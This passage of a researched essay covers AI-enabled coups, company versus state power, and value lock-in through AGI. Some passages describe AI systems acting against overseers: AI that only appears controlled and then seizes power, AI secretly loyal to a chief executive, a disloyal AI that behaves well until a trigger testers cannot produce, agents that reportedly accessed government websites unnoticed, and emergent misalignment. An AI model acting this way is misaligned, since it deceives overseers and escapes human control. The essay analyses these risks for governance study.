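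These factors can reinforce one another. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, the head of a centralised American project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes military AI loyal to him too. Finally, he declares himself head of state. Davidson and colleagues think a future usurper would most plausibly start with moderate aims like his. Some might sincerely believe that they had to take control to prevent a catastrophe.

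A would-be dictator would face some of the same difficulties as any other AI developer. Military AI would probably have no training in coups, so a plotter would have to guess how it would respond to unfamiliar orders, and a wrong guess could be fatal. This uncertainty should deter some people, though better AI advice might reduce it. A plotter also would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

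The argument does not require AI to be well aligned, either. A leader could stage a coup with AI that only appeared to be under control, and the coup might work until the AI took power for itself.

### From one country to the world

A coup in the country with the best AI might change the rest of the world much more than a coup in most other countries would. In the LessWrong post introducing their report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best route to world domination might be to first take over the United States, or whichever country was ahead in AI. The new ruler would inherit that country's data centres, factories, armed forces and lead in AI, and could then try to use the lead to dominate the world in the ways open to any leading state, such as developing new weapons or growing its economy faster.

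A coup would also remove the restraint that voters, legislators and exporting companies place on a democracy's leaders.

But an open coup might destroy the lead in AI that its leaders would need to dominate the world. American AI depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and allied governments might cut off supplies to a dictator. Engineers might leave or resist. China would have a stronger reason to sabotage American data centres, and it would still have its nuclear weapons.

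A slower takeover would cause less alarm. A president could keep elections and courts in place while loyal AI monitored opponents, spread propaganda and found weaknesses in the constitution. The country's allies might keep supplying it with chips throughout, since allies often disagree about when a country has stopped being a democracy.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a company might not need a government's help to take power. As AI spreads, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find and repair software flaws that other AI could exploit, and auditors and police may soon need it to keep up with automated fraud or armed drones. This protection works as long as several companies have AI of similar quality. If one company's AI became vastly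 better than the rest (Cotra uses Claude as an example), no other system could defend people against it, and they would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

She describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces until they depended on it completely. If the AI was loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

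Both possibilities depend on a takeoff fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this once AI matches human researchers at AI research. Keeping several companies at a similar level of capability would reduce the danger, but a closer race would leave each less time to make its AI safe.

The usual reply is that governments would notice and take control first. One of Cotra's readers thought it much more likely that the United States would partly or fully nationalise its AI companies, and that the president's officials would decide what the AI was trained to do and when each model came out. Governments have large advantages over companies. Data centres are easy to find and have power lines that can be cut, and the police can arrest their owners. Governments can also move fast. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of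 the American steel industry overnight to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and the government gave the mills back.

However, a government would have to act before the company could defend itself, and it might not know how long it had. Unlike a steel strike, improvements to an AI company's best model can be kept secret. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50 per cent and says political institutions have no serious strategy for monitoring one.

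Events in 2026 give some support to this worry. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the SEC, in the middle of the year. The company itself had failed to notice. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish violations.

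A government that trusts companies to check themselves is less likely to notice if one is becoming too powerful. It could still change its mind quickly, especially if it felt threatened, and the same administration had already shown it was willing to fight an AI company.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

That company was Anthropic, which the administration barred from federal contracts because it kept its restrictions on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to decide for itself how to use the AI it bought.

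The two restrictions covered uses that would help a leader seize power, because a president who can watch everyone and whose weapons need no soldiers depends on far fewer people. From this point of view, Anthropic was acting as a check on the government, like an official who refuses an order. But nobody had elected Anthropic's managers, and a company that decides what an army may do has some of the power that worries Cotra.

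The government came out ahead of Anthropic, but less easily than its legal powers would suggest. It found other suppliers, and Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts survived in court. However, the armed forces reportedly struggled to stop using the company's models.

Competition between AI companies explains much of this result. Because the department could buy from others, Anthropic could not dictate terms to it or stop the government from getting AI with fewer restrictions. If Anthropic had been the only company with AI good enough to win a war, the government would have had to accept its conditions or take it over. We can therefore learn little from this case about a company with an overwhelming lead. It does show that an American government will use severe measures against a leading AI company, even when its own forces depend on that company's products.

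### Autocrats, presidents and partnerships

If governments take control of AI, the danger comes from heads of government instead of chief executives. Autocrats start with an advantage because they have no democracy to overthrow. Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy has an 80 per cent chance of leading the world in AI and an autocracy has a 20 per cent chance. If the democracy's leader would then have a one in four chance of using the AI to escape all control at home, the chance of a democratic leader gaining unchecked power over the leading country is 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), the same as for an autocrat.

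Autocrats also have more to gain from loyal machines. They have to watch their generals and party rivals constantly, and their officials tend to hide bad news. AI could replace the generals and read the figures without relying on officials. It could strengthen even an autocrat whose country never gained a lead over others, although that would not produce a singleton.

The leader of a democracy has legal command of the armed forces and, usually, more advanced AI companies to call on. The main obstacles are people with independent authority, such as judges, legislators, state governors and officers who have sworn to defend the constitution. AI could weaken these obstacles even if the army stayed human. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritise presidential orders. Officials resign in protest, which speeds up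 their replacement, and the courts let the plan go ahead.

A partnership between a head of government and an AI company could be more dangerous than either alone, because each could remove the other's biggest problem. The company's biggest problem is that the government can regulate, raid or nationalise it. The head of government needs AI that is both powerful and obedient, which only the company knows how to make. A president could offer the company contracts and legal protection in return for early access to its models and a say in how they are trained.

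Such partners would have good reason to distrust each other. The company could build AI that secretly obeyed its chief executive, and the president could have the chief executive arrested. The partnership might be too divided to act as one agent until one side won or both found a way to make binding commitments to each other.

### How likely each route is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in control of it intend. The post is pseudonymous and also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

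Heads of government account for most of the risk. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger coming and has the means to stop it.

The 23 per cent would be lower without the two assumptions. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 60 per cent chance of being solved, the chance of all three together is about 11 per cent. The 23 per cent also leaves out singletons with more rulers, such as a democracy that dominated the world while its 300 million citizens still controlled its leaders. China's Politburo, which began its current term in 2022 with 24 members, would only just count towards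 that figure.

The figures rest almost entirely on judgement. By nonplus's own account, they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose mistakes, but it can also magnify them, and hardly anyone can tell a 60 per cent chance from a 70 per cent one for an event with no precedent. For example, if a route has five obstacles and each has a 60 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five is about 8 per cent. It falls to 3 per cent if each chance is 50 per cent, and rises to 17 per cent if each is 70.

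The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, because readers can check the reasons behind it. The low figure for companies, for instance, depends on the claim that governments would notice in time. Anyone who agrees with Cotra that a company could pull ahead within months should raise that figure, and anyone who expects early nationalisation should raise the figures for heads of government.

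### Concentration without a coup

A few people could also end up in control without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, has since given more attention to this possibility. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes extreme power concentration as a small group having de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. She argues that gradual changes can lead to this, as well as deliberate power grabs.

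Her summary of the 80,000 Hours article, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, explains that automation reduces the value of human labour, lets small groups direct large AI workforces, and may give one developer a huge lead. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* explains the first effect as capital substituting for labour, and adds that far fewer people own much capital than can work.

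As a rough calculation, suppose the richest 1 per cent of a country earn 8 per cent of all wages and 35 per cent of all income from capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, this group gets about 19 per cent of the total. If automation cuts wages to 5 per cent of national income, it gets about 34 per cent. That is a large rise, but the richest 1 per cent of Americans are more than three million people with many different interests, so automation alone would not put 25 people in charge.

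Getting from three million people to 25 would require something else, such as one company pulling so far ahead that most of the income from AI went to its owners. Davidson and colleagues mention that a company with a lasting monopoly could legally buy most of a country's resources and in effect become its government. Voters could stop this as long as elections worked, but they would have to see where it was leading, and each step might look like ordinary business.

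People might also lose power without any small group gaining it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration, in which a few actors hold most of the power, from a "power shift", in which many actors still hold it but none of them are human. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end in either. Only concentration among humans could lead to a human-machine singleton, and even then those few people would have to be able to act together and keep everyone else from gaining power.

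### Whose interests the fear of superintelligence serves

Some critics think that this discussion helps the people it warns about. O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in the Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the idea of a coming superintelligence has little basis in scientific consensus and comes largely from the companies building AI. Their leaders warn of catastrophe while racing to create the technology, which O'Sullivan calls "politics masked as predictions". The warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires a great deal of money, little regulation and very few decision-makers. Meanwhile, governments set up task forces on hypothetical systems and give less attention to warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance or people living under automated weapons.

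Part of this criticism applies to the work on coups. Davidson and colleagues cite the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a footnote to show that very advanced AI could arrive within five to ten years. Their argument is about the danger of powerful executives, so it should not rely too heavily on predictions from those executives, who all benefit if investors and governments believe them. In the same footnote, they also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI was between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition.

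But a prediction can be true even if the companies have an interest in it. O'Sullivan called superintelligence theoretical in December 2025. It still does not exist, but AI now does a substantial part of AI research. The evidence for this includes an outside assessment as well as the companies' own statements.

His example of American regulation is also evidence both for and against his account. President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, which had to share technical information with the government. The order may have drawn attention away from present harms, as O'Sullivan argues, but it burdened the most powerful companies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House commitment of September 2026 fits O'Sullivan's account better, since it left the companies in charge of their own audits.

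Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced AI, what research they may do and how much the public may see. Davidson and colleagues share this worry, describing restrictions that apply to everyone except the chief executive. They recommend giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities, which would mean accepting some of the risk of misuse that leads companies to restrict access.

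## What value lock-in means and why past regimes did not last

The third step of the argument is that the values of a singleton's leaders could stay in force for thousands or even millions of years, although leaders die and many change their minds. Researchers call this value lock-in. History seems to count against it, since no regime has lasted that long, and some that promised to last forever fell within decades. How much this evidence matters depends on what has to last.

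### Four definitions

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He applies the idea mainly to catastrophes, which could lead to human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia of little or no value.

The physicist Jess Riedel writes in *Value lock-in notes* (2021) that if an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes lock-in as a value system, or set of value systems, taking control of the world or part of it and persisting for an extremely long time.

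Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define global value lock-in by what an observer could predict. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. This must remain true for at least millions of years. This hypothetical observer knows far more than anyone does today and has watched millions of similar civilisations, but still cannot predict things like the weather.

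The four definitions give different answers in four test cases:

| Case | Almost impossible to change | AGI singleton with stable values | Value system persists | Few values remain likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | No | No | Lock-in, but not of values |
| Constitution with an amendment rule | The rule, but not the laws | If an AGI singleton enforces it | If the values behind it last | If voters are predictable |
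| Society that has reflected and is unlikely to change its mind | No | If an AGI singleton acts on its views | Yes, if it keeps them | Yes |
| Ruler who can still change his mind | Depends who is asking | No | If he never does | If he is very unlikely to |

Extinction settles much of the future, but it leaves no powerful actors and therefore no values to lock in. However, if an AI killed everyone and kept pursuing a fixed goal, all four definitions would apply.

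The constitution is harder to classify. Suppose it lets two-thirds of the world's voters change any law, but nobody can abolish the vote. An AGI singleton that enforced it would have one fixed value, obedience to the constitution, while the laws kept changing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. The future is still open if those people might decide almost anything, but it would hardly be open if an amendment needed 99 per cent of the vote. In Germany, two-thirds majorities in parliament can amend most of the constitution, but one clause forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy.

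Ord's definition is hard to apply to the ruler. He has all the power to change things, so whether his society is locked in depends on whose abilities count. The definition is even harder to apply to a machine built to dislike certain changes, since it may be able to make them but never do so. This is why Finnveden and colleagues prefer to ask what is likely to happen. They admit that their definition treats a thoughtful society with settled convictions the same as one that rashly locked in its first guess.

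Their definition also covers lock-in that nobody chose. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* describes a future in which rival societies of digital people compete for resources forever, and the most aggressive and hardest-working come to fill the galaxy. No singleton would exist, but the values of the powerful would be fairly predictable.

MacAskill has since moved away from the term "lock-in". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* objects that the term suggests a state nobody can escape, which leaves out powerful people who could change society at any time but keep deciding not to. This second possibility may be more realistic for a human-machine singleton. Finnveden and colleagues' definition includes both possibilities, so it is the closest to the third and fourth steps.

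### Rulers, institutions and values

A ruler, an institution and a value can each last without the other two. José Eduardo dos Santos remained president of Angola from 1979 to 2017, even though his party gave up Marxism-Leninism and the country moved from one-party rule to multi-party elections during that time. The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 under a series of leaders, but Mao Zedong would have strongly opposed its economic policy today. Christianity outlived the western Roman Empire, which had made it the state religion.

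Political scientists count the fall of a ruler separately from the fall of a regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes. When an autocrat loses power, democrats take over, or someone from the same leadership group replaces him and the regime continues, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another, so the end of a dictatorship is weak evidence that similar methods of rule have ended.

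A singleton could last in the same three ways. If its AI obeyed one immortal person, the same ruler would stay in power, but that ruler's opinions might change. If the AI obeyed whoever held an office, the institution would last, but each new holder could have new aims. If the AI obeyed a written charter, a value might last long after the founders had come to regret it. Only the third is value lock-in in itself, although a stubborn ruler or carefully chosen successors could also lock in values.

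### What past regimes would have needed

Some rulers clearly wanted their values to last forever. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of Egyptian gods other than the sun disc Aten and gave monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

Even a small risk of collapse adds up. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance has an even chance of lasting almost 700. A regime would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No government has come near this, so the few unusually stable countries don't show that lock-in is possible. Anyone who believes it is possible has to explain why the causes of past collapses would go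 away.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons past regimes did not last: foreign intervention, ageing and succession, technological and social change, and rebellion. Karnofsky adds that governments have had little ability to monitor everything in their societies, that natural events have disrupted them, and that most of today's governments are trying to improve people's lives and do not want to keep everything as it is. His last point somewhat weakens the historical objection, because if a government never tried to freeze its society, its history is little evidence of whether it could have.

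### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before the Allies destroyed it. The economist Bryan Caplan uses this example in his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008; excerpted on Econlib in 2005). He asks whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If they were accidental, later totalitarians could learn from earlier regimes and last much longer. The Reich's short life looks accidental, since it fell because it attacked stronger countries.

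Foreigners can also weaken a regime just by living better than its citizens. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. Any totalitarian state with neighbours needs successors who believe in the system, but it also has to send some of them abroad or let them read foreign reports, and what they learn may destroy their belief.

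Japan came close to avoiding both dangers. From the seventeenth century its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, severely restricted contact with foreigners, and according to the geographer Jared Diamond, the country almost completely gave up guns, though historians have disputed how completely. This isolation lasted until 1853, when an American fleet sailed into Edo Bay and demanded trade. The government began to rearm, and the shogunate fell within 15 years. It had been stable for over two centuries, but only because no stronger outsider had taken much interest in Japan.

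None of this would matter in a world with no outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues also note that the absence of a world government so far is weak evidence about the future, because until recently nobody had the technology to run one. Before the telegraph cables of the nineteenth century, an order took weeks or months to cross an ocean.

### Ageing and succession

Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Stalin died in March 1953, and less than three years later his successor Khrushchev denounced his crimes to a party congress. Mao died in 1976, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had begun to open the economy. One possible reason for such changes, given in an exchange with readers on Caplan's blog (*The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*), is that a founder who gets rid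 of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself leaves only milder people to take over. North Korea may be different because the founder could groom his own son.

A change of leader does not always lead to a softer regime. In a Kellogg Institute interview, the political scientist Minxin Pei says China came "quite close" to political liberalisation in 1987, when the reformer Zhao Ziyang became party chief with Deng Xiaoping's support. Two years later the party removed Zhao and crushed the protests in Beijing. In his book on the period, Pei argues that economic reform eventually revived totalitarianism.

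Most regimes also survive the death of a dictator. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 cases of dictators dying in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of them, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years when a leader died in office, compared with 32 per cent when autocrats left in other ways. A leader who dies in office has usually kept his supporters' loyalty, and they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges.

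These figures are compatible with Caplan's view, because a regime can survive its leader's death and still change its policies enormously, as the Soviet regime did after Stalin and the Chinese regime did after Mao. The risk to a regime also accumulates over generations. If each handover had an independent 87 per cent chance of leaving the regime intact, only about half of regimes would survive five handovers, and about 6 per cent would survive 20.

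### Four more years

If death is such an important source of change, a cure for ageing could make dictatorships last much longer. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report two very different estimates. Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still have been ruling Russia if he had made himself immortal. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, used data on political leaders to model a world in which authoritarian rulers did not age. He found that their average time in power would rise by only about four years, from roughly 12.

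According to Sandberg, relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most fall to "the other scary people they surround themselves with". The risk of losing power is high for a new dictator, drops as he removes his rivals, and then slowly rises again, partly because he ages. Even a dictator who did not age would face ambitious colleagues.

An average reign of 16 years corresponds to a yearly risk of losing power of about 6 per cent, if the risk is constant. At that rate, Stalin would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of ruling for another 65 years, from his death in 1953 until 2018. Caplan's 80 per cent implies a yearly risk of only about 0.3 per cent. Stalin's actual risk may have been somewhere in between, since by 1953 he was long past the dangerous early years and had killed most of his possible rivals.

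The average also understates the effect on the dictators who matter most here, those who would otherwise rule until they died of old age. Suppose that nine in ten dictators lose power for reasons unrelated to age. A cure for ageing that gave the tenth another 40 years in power would raise the average by only four years. Research by Erica Frantz suggests that such dictators exist. She told Meduza (2023), in *A very grim portrait*, that once personalist rulers have been in power for 20 years, as Vladimir Putin has, death in office becomes the main way they leave. Even then, the regime outlives them about 80 per cent of the time. The average age of dictators has also risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55.

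Sandberg's estimate is a good reason to doubt that longer lives alone would produce eternal dictators. It is much less reassuring about a ruler with loyal AI, because such a ruler could do without the colleagues who overthrow most dictators.

### New technology and rebellion

New technology can favour some values over others. Printing helped Martin Luther's followers more than it helped the Pope, because they had more to gain from cheap pamphlets that bypassed the church's control of preaching. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill as saying that cultures also spread through immigration, by coping better with a new environment, or by having more children. All these mechanisms require competing value systems. MacAskill argues that if the world converged on one value system, there would be much less pressure on it to change.

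Finnveden and colleagues similarly think new technology would rarely overturn a power that was already dominant, since a small advantage for its opponents would not make up for being far weaker. But new technology could still bring a singleton's values into conflict, so that it could not keep them all even if it kept all its power. In their example, a government wants to stay in power, obey its citizens' wishes and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the citizens to want a different government, the government would have to give up one of these aims.

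Rebellions succeed in two main ways. Often the regime's own supporters desert it. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest after the army stopped defending him, and soldiers shot him three days later. More rarely, rebels win even though the regime's forces keep fighting, as formerly enslaved people did against Napoleon's army in Haiti. AI that never changed sides would keep rebellions like Romania's from succeeding, and a large enough advantage in weapons would do the same for those like Haiti's.

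Not every coup brings change, either. In January 1992, Algeria's army forced out the president and cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win. It acted to keep the existing order and largely succeeded, though its action led to a civil war.

### What a singleton would still face

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no foreign conquest or revolution can succeed against it while it remains one. But the definition does not guarantee that a singleton will last. A state could have this ability for 50 years, then lose it through neglect or a bad mistake and stop being a singleton.

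A world singleton would have no neighbours from the start. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, although he thinks it might end if one power got far ahead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Caplan's dilemma would also mostly disappear, since future leaders would have no better-off country to visit. They could still read history or notice that the system failed by its own standards. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, justified many of his reforms by appealing to Lenin.

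Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and then lasting for a thousand years or more. He worried that people who want a world government to protect humanity from other disasters could bring about a totalitarian one. His figure is a guess, made when few people expected AI to take over the work of soldiers and officials soon. The historical evidence behind it is also thin, because there have been only a handful of totalitarian states and all of them had neighbours.

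A singleton's leaders would still age and need successors, unless it cured ageing or had AI carry on its founders' wishes. It would also face palace coups, which could replace its ruler and perhaps its values without ending its control of the world. New technologies and new generations would continue to change what people wanted, and its leaders could change their minds. Aliens are the only outside threat that Finnveden and colleagues take seriously, but even in models with generous assumptions about alien life, first contact is billions of years away.

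### Beliefs that outlasted their rulers

Regimes have come and gone, but some religions and legal traditions have lasted for centuries or millennia. Judaism and Buddhism are well over 2,000 years old. Lawyers in much of Europe and Latin America still use concepts from the Roman law that the emperor Justinian's officials compiled in the sixth century, and English common law dates back to the twelfth century.

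MacAskill's main example is Confucianism. It began as one of many competing philosophies in ancient China, during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. It taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to authority, according to the summary of the book in Happier World's *What is value lock-in*. The Qin dynasty, which united China in 221 BC, favoured a rival school and tried to suppress the others. The Han dynasty that replaced it later made Confucianism the official doctrine, and officials studied the Confucian classics for most of the next 2,000 years, through many changes of dynasty.

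MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it sets. The blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" one of the contentious claims his argument depends on. The history of Confucianism only partly supports it. China abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, the last emperor abdicated in 1912, and by the 1960s Mao's Red Guards were smashing Confucian temples. Slavery also seemed entrenched, having existed for thousands of years on most continents, but then almost every country outlawed it within about two centuries. MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, so slavery could conceivably have lasted.

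These traditions had an advantage over any regime because they did not depend on a single government. Their followers kept copies of the texts in many places, so if a hostile ruler destroyed a community in one country, others could survive elsewhere. But their teachings changed more than their names did. Christians read the same gospels for centuries while changing their minds about slavery and about lending money at interest. A text preserves its writers' words but not their judgement, so each generation of readers has to guess what the writers would have thought about new questions.

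## How a dominant system could keep its values fixed

With AI, a state could preserve its founders' judgement in a mind that later generations could question, as well as in a written text. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that once AGI exists, an institution could store detailed values without losing any information and give its work to AI that acts on them faithfully. They argue that an institution that started with uncontested economic and military power could also protect itself against almost anything that might overthrow it. They claim only that this is feasible, and that AI about as capable as people would be enough.

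### A mind in storage

A whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of one person's brain, could answer questions about cases the person never faced, for as long as someone kept it. If that technology never arrives, an AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and later predict what they would have thought about new ones. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

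But stored copies of Hamilton and Madison would have disagreed about the Constitution. Less than four years after the convention that drafted it, Hamilton thought it allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison thought it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating one, so the answer from a copy of him would depend on the year it was made. A government could settle the matter by choosing one mind and one date, but it would then be preserving one person's opinions at one time, which may not be what the founders had agreed on as a group.

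Keeping the stored mind intact is much easier. Digital computers work with discrete numbers, so a copy can be exact, and comparing several copies reveals an occasional fault in one of them. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The table shows how often the majority would be wrong if each copy had a 1 per cent error rate. The last column adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that affects every copy at once.

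| Copies | Independent errors only | With shared errors added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.1% |

Extra copies almost eliminate independent errors but do not correct errors that all the copies share. A flaw in a chip that every data centre uses would be a shared error. Any mistake the founders made in describing their values would also be shared, and error correction would preserve it along with everything else.

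More efficient error-correcting codes need far less extra storage than whole copies. Computers can also protect a calculation by doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that a calculation with w steps then needs work proportional to w log w, so the work per step only doubles when the calculation grows from a million steps to a trillion.

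Earthquakes and fires destroy whole buildings, so the copies have to be far apart. Suppose that five data centres on different continents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and that the institution replaces any it loses before the next year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 10 billion, or about one in 10,000 over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to disagree about the survival of the data.

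### Workers that act on the values

An institution's stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them, and human officials have always had goals of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think AI workers could be more dependable. Developers could design them to care about little besides the institution's goal, test them in many simulated emergencies, and read some of their internal computations. Testers at least as intelligent as the AI would know which clues might reveal that an emergency was simulated, and could remove them.

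A disloyal AI could still wait for a signal that testers cannot produce. For example, it might behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. Finding the factors could take longer than any test, but the AI could check them instantly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets a situation unlike those in its tests, and looking inside it for plans of this kind. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection.

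All of this assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues expect that solving a relatively easy version of the problem would be enough. Human-level AI would suffice, so nobody would have to align anything far more intelligent than people. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, either. A ruler might prefer an AI that shares most of his values to a long line of heirs who each share a little less.

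But only an institution that already dominates has these advantages. A human-machine singleton would have won its position with AI that it built during a race, and it would have to trust that AI to help test the AI's successors. In 2026, METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment even in much weaker models. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if nobody solves alignment in time, AI with other aims will probably rule the world. Values that no person chose might then become fixed instead.

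### Keeping the values from drifting

Error correction makes a computer process information correctly, but it can't prevent changes that come from correct processing, such as an AI learning something that changes its goals. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. An AI need not get hungry or old, and its developers might make it indifferent to social pressure, but it would be of little use if it couldn't learn.

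Learning can also change what a goal refers to. An AI ordered to protect citizens might find, centuries later, that some of those claiming citizenship are computer copies of dead people. It would then have to decide what "citizen" means, and different answers would commit it to very different policies.

Finnveden and colleagues would put such questions to the original mind. Suppose a charter bans weapons of mass destruction, and engineers later want to build a device that could deflect asteroids but also destroy cities. The institution could start ten fresh copies of the stored mind and brief each one differently. If all ten approved the device, the charter would probably allow it. If the copies that heard about the cities first all refused and the others all agreed, the answer would depend on the order of the briefing, so the charter would not really have settled the question. A cautious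 institution could then choose whichever option was clearly not catastrophic.

Most work does not raise such questions. For short tasks, the institution could reset the AI to a well-tested state each time. An AI working on a research project needs a longer memory, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject could check each new design. Even if the copies didn't fully understand a design, they might recognise that it was dangerous.

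The institution would also have to decide how many of its systems should interpret the charter. If every system interpreted it separately, small differences could grow into conflicts. With a central group of judges, the other systems would only have to be loyal to the judges and ask them when something was unclear. A fault in the judges would then affect everyone, although several independent groups of judges could check one another.

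At the extreme, an institution could forbid any philosophical research that might unsettle its values. Even values that people would reject after examining them could then last indefinitely. The institution could also stop all technological change, so that no new dilemmas arose. But if it stopped too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. A ban on dangerous ideas would also need a censor that could recognise them without being persuaded by them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using weak AI to detect arguments that have already caused trouble, but this would help less against new arguments.

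They also mention a deeper objection, that all sufficiently thoughtful institutions might eventually reach similar conclusions, for instance because there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could keep very different values. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

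### Whether values can stay separate from learning

These precautions would matter less if an AI's values were separate from its knowledge, so that it could learn anything without wanting anything new. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that complete separation is unrealistic, because knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms to serve survival and growth. This is a reason to expect the two to be intertwined in people. But AI developers can try designs that evolution never did, so experiments on AI are better evidence of whether they can be separated in an AI.

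Some of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappears when the examples present the same code as material for a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, and that researchers still disagree about its cause.

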